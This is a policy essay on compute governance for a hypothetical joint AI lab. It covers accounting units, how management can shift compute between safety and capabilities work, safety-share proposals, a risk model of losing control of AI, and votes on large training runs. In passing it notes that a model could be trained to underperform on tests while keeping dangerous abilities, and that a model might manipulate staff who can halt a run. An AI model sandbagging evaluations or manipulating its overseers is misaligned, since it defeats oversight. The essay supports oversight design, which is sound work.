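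In reinforcement learning, most of the chip time goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which are a form of inference, and much less into updating its weights. Both should count towards the approved compute. Even then, a count in FLOP can understate how much chip time the work uses. Ten million H100-hours yield 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in ordinary training at 40% utilisation, but only 3.6 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning at 10%. Under a run limit of 10^25 FLOP, management would need a vote for the first job but not the second, though both occupy the same chips for the same time. A lab that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would need a second voting threshold, set in reference-chip hours.

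Developers often train a model on text written by another model. In distillation, a smaller "student" learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues call this the most serious loophole. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, which helped produce it. An envelope already includes the teacher's hours in the year the lab used them, but the run limit has to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

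This second rule can cover too many models. If the council has approved a teacher of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, every student of that teacher, however small, will exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP and need its own vote. The council could avoid this by approving the teacher together with a defined group of students.

**Models that do research.** AI systems can write code, plan experiments and analyse results for the lab's own staff. This work looks the same on the chip as answering questions from the public, so management could charge it to the inference envelope. In the invented lab, that would give capabilities research access to another 10 million GPU-hours. The resolution should require management to charge such work to the programme that uses the results. Casper and colleagues acknowledge a related grey area, basic research that may feed into a later model, and rely on written justifications rather than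 a sharp line. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, so a lab with a similar split could greatly change the apparent size of its research by relabelling part of its inference.

**Outside models and services.** When the lab pays for answers from another company's model, it won't know how much compute they took. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the market value of compute. At the October transaction price, a $1 million bill would count as about 365,000 H100-hours. They would not count the compute used to train models that anyone can download for free, partly because the records are often poor, except possibly when the developer itself released the model shortly beforehand. Under a run limit, this exemption is risky because the lab could download a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and add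 9 × 10^24 of its own without ever asking the council. A lower limit for further training of large open models would deal with this.

Casper and colleagues also want to exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. The exemption makes sense for a regulator, who doesn't want developers to skip tests to stay below a threshold. In a lab's budget it would do harm, because the council can't find out whether the safety team received its compute hours if nobody counts them. The run limit could leave out safety tests, but the envelopes should include all work.

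Casper and colleagues would have developers report each activity's purpose, how they calculated its compute, and the evidence for any estimate or exemption. A joint lab's management could send the same report to the council's expert advisers. Much of the paperwork would concern the run limit, because the scheduling software records the hours automatically.

### When new chips arrive

Suppose the council has granted capabilities research 50 million H100-hours for the year, and the lab installs B200s halfway through. Measured by maximum speed at 16 bits, one B200 is worth 2.3 H100s, so the full year's grant converts to 22 million B200-hours. But in its Blackwell data sheet, Nvidia projects that B200s would train one particular model three times as fast as H100s when tens of thousands of chips are used. At that rate, the grant would be under 17 million B200-hours. Management would prefer the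 lower rate, since it gives the programme more hours on the new chips.

The disagreement is larger for Rubin, which is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits but 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits. Nvidia's claim that Rubin can train a model with a quarter of the chips is therefore plausible for low-precision training, but a team that needs 16-bit numbers would need far more than a quarter. No single figure from a data sheet can settle how to convert between the chips. The LHC's funding agencies avoid this problem by using a physics benchmark, and a joint lab could build a similar one from typical AI jobs.

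A resolution could put this into four rules:

1. The reference chip is the server version of the H100, at 16 bits and without sparsity, and it remains the reference after the lab has retired its last one.
2. Before a new type of chip enters service, independent experts run the same set of jobs on it and on the reference chip. The set includes a large training job, reinforcement learning and small experiments. The experts then publish the conversion rate.
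3. On the day the new chips start work, the lab converts what remains of each envelope at that rate. Any additional capacity goes into a reserve that management can't use until the council has allotted it.
4. The experts repeat the measurement every six months, since better software can make the same chip faster. A new rate applies only to hours that the programmes have not yet used.

The last rule follows Casper and colleagues, who recommend reviewing accounting standards quarterly or twice a year. Under this rule, management may find during a long project that its remaining hours have shrunk, so the council could let a run that has already started finish at the old rate. A run limit in FLOP needs no conversion between chips, as long as each operation counts once at any precision. The council would still have to review the limit as better methods get more capability out of the same FLOP.

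Using one conversion rate for the whole lab can shift resources between programmes. Suppose the safety team has 20 million H100-hours, which become 8.7 million B200-hours at a rate of 2.3. If its small experiments run only 1.5 times as fast on the new chips, the team can do 13 million H100-hours' worth of work, about a third less than the council approved. The capabilities programme, whose large training jobs run three times as fast, can do about 30% more than approved. Separate rates for each programme would correct this, but they would make the conversion table longer and give management more rates to dispute.

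## Moving resources between safety and capabilities work

Even when the budget uses an exact unit, a council's vote for safety research may not increase the amount of research done. Management may have planned to do that research anyway, and can respond by moving its own resources elsewhere. Economists call this problem *fungibility*, the ease with which a resource granted for one purpose can end up serving another.

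### When an earmark changes nothing

Suppose that management of the invented lab is free to divide its 80 million GPU-hours a year, and plans to give 30 million to safety research, 40 million to capabilities research and 10 million to inference. The member states then earmark 20 million hours for safety research. Management counts these towards the 30 million it had planned and adds only 10 million more. Safety research still gets 30 million hours and capabilities research still gets 40 million. The earmark would have had no effect, even though the records would correctly show that the safety team used every earmarked hour.

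Foreign aid donors have the same difficulty. If a donor pays for a school that a government would have built anyway, the government can spend the money it saves on something else. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) found that governments that received loans earmarked for agriculture, education and energy cut their own spending in those areas. Loans for transport and communication did go where the donors intended.

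Estimates for health aid show how uncertain the size of the effect is. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) estimated that governments spent $0.43 to $1.14 less of their own money on health for each dollar of health aid they received. Batniji and Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012 and found that the estimate was not robust when they excluded outliers and doubtful figures. The effect is hard to estimate partly because nobody can observe what a government would have spent without the aid.

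A council can't observe management's alternative plan either. Whatever that plan is, a minimum for safety research gives it the larger of two amounts, the one the council voted and the one management would have provided anyway:

| Management's plan for safety without a vote | What the council votes | What safety gets | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 20 units earmarked from the states' contribution | 30 units | None |
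| 15 units | 20 units earmarked from the states' contribution | 20 units | 5 more |
| 30 units | At least 40 units from all sources | 40 units | 10 more |
| 20 units, cut from 30 to catch up with a rival | At least 30 units from all sources | 30 units | 10 more |

The last row shows a reason to approve a minimum even when it changes nothing at first. Management has little reason to object to a minimum of 30 units in a year when it already wants to use 30 for safety. The minimum starts to constrain management when a competitor releases a better model and management wants the safety team's chips.

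A council that divides all of the lab's compute has more power than an aid donor, who controls only one of a government's sources of income, because management has no units of its own to withdraw from safety work. But this requires the vote to cover every source of compute. Suppose the states supply 80 units and reserve 25% of them, or 20 units, for safety. If management rents another 40 units and gives them all to capabilities research, safety's share of the total falls to 17%. If the council had reserved 25% of compute from all sources, the safety team would have received 30 units.

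Management also has a reason to understate its planned safety work before the vote. If it says that it can spare only 10 units for safety, a council that insists on 20 will think it has won a concession. The best check is the record of earlier years, but a new lab has none, so for the first budget the council would have to compare the request with what other developers spend.

### Whether compute is harder to move than money

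Compute looks like a good candidate for an earmark that is hard to evade. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which any number of people can copy and use at once. The safety and capabilities programmes can share a training method, but they can't both have full use of a chip in the same hour, and the scheduling software records which of them had it. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, far more than management could free up through small savings.

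When chips are scarce, management can't quickly replace the ones it gives up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a registration statement in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. A joint lab in that position might have the money for another 20 million GPU-hours and still have to wait until the next budget year for the chips.

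Compute is harder than money to bring into the lab but easier to move around once it is there, because the same chips can serve every purpose. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) quotes the filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company plans and assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A cluster that tests a model for deception on Monday can train the next model on Tuesday without a purchase or a new contract, whereas turning a safety team's salaries into chips would take many months.

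Anthropic's accounts show how much a developer can change how it divides its compute in a year. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, while total compute spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 half-year total went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

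There are some technical limits to moving compute between safety and capabilities work. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it warns investors that its infrastructure could become poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. A council could use such limits to protect safety work by giving the safety team separate machines that are of little use for large training runs. But the team could not then run experiments at the scale of the newest models, where the dangers may first appear.

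Management can also grant the safety team all its compute but withhold other resources it needs. Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and human expertise as the other inputs to AI development. The 20 million GPU-hours that the invented council originally granted for safety are equivalent to 2,500 chips for the whole year. If management assigns ten researchers to the work, each has 250 chips and probably can't design experiments fast enough to use them all. If it also denies them the weights of the latest model, they can only study an older one. By the summer many of the safety hours would be unused, and management could reasonably ask for them back. So the council needs to know how many people the safety team has and which models it can access, as well as how many hours it has used.

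The shortage of people may matter less in future. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

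At the October transaction price for an H100, $18,000 buys about 6,600 GPU-hours, or 0.03% of the hypothetical lab's 20 million. If agents did as well on other safety problems, a small team could make good use of a much larger grant of compute. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, though, because two people working 40 hours each would spend only a tenth as much time on the task as the agents did. The task also had a measurable result to improve, which a lot of safety research lacks.

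### What developers have promised and what they report

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions.

The words "to date" in OpenAI's pledge fixed the amount at its mid-2023 level, while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years after the end of 2023, as Epoch AI estimates, a fifth of its compute at the start of that period was only 1.2% of its compute at the end. The true percentage could be higher, because "secured" might include chips ordered but not yet received. The pledge also left unclear whether the safety team would have a fifth of that capacity throughout the four years or a fixed total of GPU-hours to use over that time.

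OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than usage records, but Leike's public remark is consistent with their account. A pledge in GPU-hours per year, with a published account of their use, would have been much easier to check.

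In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a share of money, so a lab could meet the target without giving its safety team enough compute. The target is also broader than safety research because it includes ethical use.

*Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute. Gan points out that the estimate covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. That week could have fallen just before a model's release, when safety testing is heaviest, or in a quiet period between large projects.

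These figures are hard to compare because they are percentages of different totals. The table applies them to the invented lab, where capabilities and safety research together have 70 million GPU-hours.

| Promise or estimate | Percentage of what | Equivalent in the invented lab (million GPU-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | 16, or 4 if the pledge meant one stock of hours for four years |
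| Bengio and colleagues' call, 2024 | At least a third of research budgets | 23, if it applied to research compute |
| Anthropic's estimate, 2026 | About 6% of research compute in one week | 4 |

The council's 20 million hours for safety would be nearly five times Anthropic's estimated share. If the lab's managers had priorities like Anthropic's, the earmark would far exceed what they would have allocated to safety anyway. But the gap would also give them a strong reason to count other work as safety research.

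Governments have not so far asked companies to commit a specific amount of compute to safety research. As Gan notes, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to monitoring, internal controls and outside auditors but sets no such amount.

### Research that serves both purposes

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Difficult hacking tasks can measure whether a model is dangerous, but they can also train the next model to hack better. When interpretability researchers find out why a model fails at long calculations, their colleagues can use the finding to fix the problem.

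Managers can exploit this without lying. If they have 20 million hours reserved for safety research, they will choose the safety projects that help their next model most. Each of those projects would pass an honest review, but research with no commercial use, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, would get whatever hours were left.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. It thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell them apart, because the company knows so much more about its own work. Instead of having a regulator classify research, *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) therefore suggests requiring each company to spend a minimum share of its compute on work whose code and results it publishes. If a company used that compute for capabilities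 research, all its competitors could use the results too. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

The group would begin with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities research. Some code could stay private with prior approval, such as code that revealed a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions case by case, but the auditors would have access to the full records and would make sure that any capabilities progress was disclosed. The government would adjust these rules until they produced useful safety research without much capabilities progress, then raise the minimum, for example to 25%.

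Companies may keep their best methods out of any experiment they have to publish, and safety researchers would then be studying systems that differ from the ones in use. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project would let auditors judge whether the work is really safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its main models. This keeps the research private but brings back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research.

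The publication rule would probably work less well in a joint lab than in a company. It relies on a lab not wanting rivals to see its capabilities research, and a public lab that already follows open-science principles, as the EU requires of EUROPA, would publish much of that research anyway. Its managers would lose nothing by using the safety team's compute hours for it. In a secret lab, publication could reveal methods the member states set up the lab to protect. Either kind of lab would need reviewers who can judge the content of the research. The council's expert advisers could do this, provided they examine the projects management rejected as well as those it chose.

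### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project also proposes minimum shares for a company's whole supply of compute. In its example, at least 70% goes to serving outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. The group acknowledges that it wrote these proposals in less than a week, and it intends them for US regulation of private developers. It recommends first piloting a safety minimum of 5–20%.

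In the invented lab, the safety minimum would match the council's original grant of 20 million GPU-hours. The minimum for customers would raise inference from 10 million hours to 56 million, which would shrink the capabilities programme from 50 million to 4 million. So the two plans protect safety research equally well. A safety share by itself does not slow capabilities research much. A council that wants to slow it has to limit it directly or reserve most of the compute for something else.

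A joint research lab might not have enough users to fill 70% of its chips. It could lend the spare capacity to universities or leave it idle. The AI Futures Project chose serving customers as the use for this capacity so that companies could keep earning money while they slow down, but a lab funded by public contributions needs that revenue much less.

A minimum for customers also creates a new way to move resources. A company could let an outside firm use its chips to generate training data and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. The equivalent risk in a joint lab is that a member state's institute would use its inference hours to produce training data and give the data to the lab.

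The group thinks even perfectly enforced shares have a drawback. Fixed percentages gain most of their extra time while AI capabilities are relatively low, but time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and better AI systems can help with safety research. Ideally, the group would regulate the risk itself, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. But it expects companies to pressure those assessors, and it considers compliance with compute shares more clear-cut, which makes it easier to catch an official who ignores a violation. A council of governments with different interests may well prefer such a rule, since its members could more easily agree on whether management had followed it.

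### A model of who should give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a lab should take extra compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. Gan's model follows one lab from when AI can fully automate coding to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months if nobody slows the work down. At baseline, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

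Capabilities research speeds up with the square root of the compute it receives:

Pace of capabilities progress = productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)

Halving the research share therefore slows progress to 71% of its previous pace, not to half. Since the lab's compute keeps growing, the work finishes after about 22 months instead of 18. Safety research also has diminishing returns:

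Speed of safety learning relative to baseline = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the lab's learning comes from studying models it has already released, which needs no dedicated compute. Doubling the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. The risk in any month depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces it:

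Monthly risk = risk without safety knowledge × e^(−safety knowledge)

Knowledge reduces all later risk, so the lab gains more from acquiring it early. Gan lets a regulator look for the allocation that minimises total risk. The regulator may take no more than 11.5% of the services customers would otherwise have received during the 18 months.

| Allocation, with capabilities research kept at 50% | Safety share | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
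|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Higher share, mostly early | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway up the capability scale | 51.0% |

Most of the fall from 75% to 51% comes from nearly tripling safety's share, but better timing contributes almost 7 percentage points without any further loss to customers. A joint lab that fixes its shares for several years would miss the gain from timing. Its member states could approve a high safety share for the early years and a lower one for later, but the lower share would take effect just when the models were most capable and states might be least willing to accept it.

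These percentages are one author's conditional scenario about a single lab, not a forecast, and Gan presents them that way. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". If the baseline probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The result depends even more on how productive safety research is. If it were a quarter as productive, a constant share of 14.5% would reduce the probability only from 97.9% to 96.8%.

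Gan's model also leaves out the fungibility problem, because it assumes that the regulator can observe every use of compute and enforce the split, and that the lab has no goals of its own. The results show what an allocation could achieve if management kept to it, but they don't help a council check whether management is doing so.

Whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research depends on what Gan calls the funding threshold. Taking a unit of compute share from capabilities research reduces risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability arrives. But it also delays the finished AI and its benefits to customers. They lose more from that delay if they can use most of the lab's chips once capabilities research has ended. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5% of the lab's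 compute. If customers could use more than that after the 18 months, the safety compute should come from them, and if they could use less, capabilities research should give up some of its share as well.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much customers value extra services. If they value them little once they have a reasonable amount, the break-even point rises above 100%, and capabilities research should contribute no matter how much compute customers could use. The same happens if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of the lab's compute. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slower capabilities work. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research alone may take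 less than 64%.

Most joint labs would have little compute to take from customers. The hypothetical lab uses only 10 million of its 80 million GPU-hours for inference. If the council wanted to raise safety research from 20 million hours to 35 million, it would have to take at least 5 million from capabilities research, even if it closed its inference service.

Gan then tests what changes if safety research also advances capabilities, assuming that each unit of safety compute contributes a fifth as much to capabilities progress as a unit spent on capabilities research. The AI Futures Project makes an equivalent assumption, that the 25% of compute it reserves for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. It treats this effect as weakening the slowdown.

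In Gan's model the leak does little direct harm. With a constant safety share of 14.5%, the probability of catastrophe is 58.7% with the leak and 58.1% without it. The larger loss arises because the regulator doesn't anticipate that safety work also improves the product, so that customers give up less than expected. A regulator who knew this in advance could have set aside more compute for safety and reduced the probability by a further 5.4 points. When safety research has no such side effect, a constant share chosen in advance is nearly as good as one chosen with full knowledge of how productive the research will be.

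The council can set a minimum share for safety work, have its advisers estimate at the yearly review how much that work improved the lab's models, and use the estimate in the next vote. This way, it doesn't need to settle whether each project is really safety research before it votes a share. If a fifth of the work done in 20 million safety hours had helped capabilities, the council could raise the safety grant to 25 million hours and take the extra 5 million from the capabilities programme. That would restore about 20 million hours of work that served only safety and remove most of management's reason to choose projects for their commercial value.

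## Training-run size as a trigger for a political vote

Even if a share of compute is reserved for safety research, management can still put the capabilities programme's entire grant into one training run. One hundred million H100-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, would cover fourteen runs of 10^25 FLOP, the size above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. The same compute could instead cover a single run above 10^26 FLOP, the corresponding threshold in California. A limit on run size would bring that single large run before the council, which has to decide where to set the limit and what happens when a run exceeds it.

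### Why the size of a run is a sign of risk

Training compute tends to predict what a model can do. As developers train a language model with more compute, its average error in predicting text falls in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at practical tasks such as programming. A more capable model can help a malicious user do more damage, and people rely on it for more important work, so its failures matter more.

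Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the use of compute in regulation but accept that every step of this argument is uncertain. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. How much damage a model good at hacking can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) also concedes that performance follows training compute "with occasional surprising leaps".

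The main attraction of compute is that management can estimate it before training starts, by multiplying the planned number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Nobody can test the model's abilities that early. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities.

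Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to find. But a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Outsiders can check the amount of compute without seeing the training data or the model's design, which would help in a lab whose member states don't fully trust one another with its secrets.

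### What the law requires above a threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to show that the model poses no such risk despite the amount of compute used. The Commission's power to fine developers who ignore these duties took effect in August 2026.

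California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on such a model when they release it, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the same threshold nationally and required companies to tell the government about such runs in advance, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

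Under all of these rules, a developer that crosses the threshold faces more scrutiny but doesn't need permission to train. A prohibition would stop the run altogether. A joint lab's run limit would fall between the two, because management could go ahead only if the council voted to approve the run.

How accurate a compute threshold has to be depends on what crossing it triggers. Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder measure of risk should have milder consequences. If the EU's threshold is too low, some harmless models get extra paperwork. A ban stops useful research if its threshold is too low and gives false reassurance if it is too high. A council that sets its threshold too low holds some unnecessary votes, which is tolerable if the votes are quick.

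The legal thresholds will also become less useful as a sign that a model is unusual. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. That growth means more work for a regulator. A council's workload needn't grow in the same way, because it deals only with its own lab's runs, but it couldn't adopt the 10^25 threshold from EU law and assume that runs above it were still the most advanced.

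A joint lab shouldn't rely on EU law to replace the council's vote on large training runs, because the AI Act exempts models that an organisation develops and uses solely for scientific research. If the lab kept a large model for its own researchers, the run limit might be the only rule that applied because of the model's size.

### Proposals that gate or cap training

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the closest published design to a run limit. In its scenario, the US government has taken over AGI development, and a board of technical experts oversees the project. An act of Congress would authorise the board to approve or refuse the training of any large model at a new compute threshold. The board would also decide whether the project's own researchers could use a finished model for certain purposes. It would concentrate on the largest models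 rather than the many small runs that test settings or fix faults.

The technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Nuclear regulators ask for something similar. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, a US reactor design has to show that its core would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. The board would vote by supermajority at several points in the life of one model:

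- before the main training run (pre-training) begins;
- after pre-training, before the team refines the model through further training;
- before staff start using the model for research or other work;
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing resources.

Under this rule, those who want to train a model have to prove their case, and the run doesn't go ahead if the board is divided. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some stage. The proposal doesn't give a FLOP figure for the thresholds, so someone would still have to choose one.

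Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts on this board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, while admitting that the two overlap. Member states' delegates would have to consider both, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might judge a weak safety case generously. A joint lab could reduce this danger by letting the council vote only on runs whose safety case its expert advisers had accepted. The council could still refuse those runs. However, this rule would give a few experts a veto in a field where experts disagree widely about the risks.

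Belfield proposes gradually introducing a similar requirement for private companies. Companies would begin by telling the government about planned frontier runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, for outside experts to review. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield would set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP at first and raise it over time so that it covers only a small number of systems. Companies would have a strong reason to cooperate, because the government could deny them large numbers of advanced chips if they refused.

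Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further, with a draft treaty between the United States, China and other states meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from the end of 2024. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

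The draft treaty also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on any model that predates it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that already exceed the main limit. Many have public weights, so the treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can stop large improvements. A council could similarly set a lower limit for further training on open models that its lab downloads.

| Rule or proposal | Size of run | What happens above it |
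|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the Commission and manages the risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer publishes information about the model |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Each new compute threshold, no figure given | An expert board votes by supermajority |
| Belfield | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | A regulator is notified, and later may have to approve the run |
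| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Training is illegal, with exceptions for some safe uses |

The figure in the draft treaty is a hundredth of the one in California's law because the two serve different aims. California wants information about the most advanced models and accepts that companies will keep building them. Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of a dangerous model, and they leave a wide margin because they don't know where the danger begins. A joint lab whose members want to build advanced AI could not work under their limit. It would need a figure that lets routine research continue but requires management to seek a vote before a large step.

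### How a staged approval could work

The following illustrative procedure combines parts of these proposals, using the invented lab with 10,000 chips and a run limit of 10^25 FLOP.

1. Management files a plan for every run above 10^23 FLOP. The plan gives the run's size and purpose, the model it starts from, and any reinforcement learning that will follow.
2. The council's expert advisers check the size against the number of weights and tokens, and add the compute behind any earlier model that the run builds on. If the total is below 10^25 FLOP, management can start.
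3. For a larger run, management also submits evaluations of the lab's previous model, a forecast of what the new one will be able to do, a security plan, and a list of test results that would make it stop.
4. The council votes within six weeks. If it doesn't reach a decision, management can't start the run.
5. An approval states the largest permitted number of FLOP and the points at which training must pause for tests. It expires if the run hasn't started within six months.

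Suppose management wants to train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the lab's assumed speed, this takes 42 million GPU-hours, or all 10,000 chips for nearly six months. The run fits within the capabilities envelope of 50 million hours but exceeds the run limit. The council might approve it on condition that training pauses for a week of testing at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and again at 4 × 10^25. If all the chips stood idle for those two weeks, the lab would lose about 4% of its yearly compute, but other programmes could use them in the meantime.

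Evaluations of the previous model are the best evidence the council will have, but they become less informative as the gap in training compute grows. If the last model was trained with 10^25 FLOP and came nowhere near being able to plan a cyberattack by itself, the council can be fairly comfortable about a run twice that size. The same result is much weaker evidence about a run ten times that size.

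Developers once wrote such steps into their own safety policies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI committed to repeating its tests for dangerous abilities at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a training run that uses each FLOP twice as efficiently counts as twice as large. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its rule with one that mainly ties testing to the models it plans to release. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports and a safety roadmap.

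A council could revive the idea by requiring a vote on any run larger than a set multiple of the largest run it has approved. To get from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the lab would need four votes if each run could be at most twice the size of the last, and two if the limit were four or six times. Smaller steps give the council better evidence at each vote, but they make the lab train models it may not otherwise need.

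The number of votes should still be manageable. Belfield expects even the few companies capable of frontier training runs to do only one or two a year, because each run takes months and much of the company's computing power. The hypothetical lab would have enough compute for one run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

A council that meets every few months can't respond to an emergency during a run. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt training at once through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The staff who called the halt would then have to justify a longer pause to progressively more senior people within hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The proposal is based on the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. From the start, a joint lab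 would need to let staff halt a run, while the council would decide whether to restart a run above the limit.

### When size is a poor guide to risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale, and that no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. One of her examples is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

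Comparing Falcon 180B with Llama 3 8B by number of weights makes compute look like a worse measure than it is. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, that is roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's weights but used about a fifth of its compute. Llama is still the better model, which is a serious problem for a fixed compute limit.

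Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see compute as an easy first filter for finding the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments should then decide which safeguards a model needs. On this view, it is acceptable for a threshold to catch some harmless models, because nobody has to take expensive measures just because a model exceeds it.

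The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to revise the threshold and use other measures beside it. They disagree mainly about whether compute is a good enough measure for choosing which models to examine more closely. A filter is safe only if it rarely misses a dangerous model, and Heim and Koessler's defence of compute deals better with false alarms than with misses. Misses are also the bigger problem for a council, because an unnecessary vote delays it by a few weeks, but it never hears about a dangerous run that falls below the limit.

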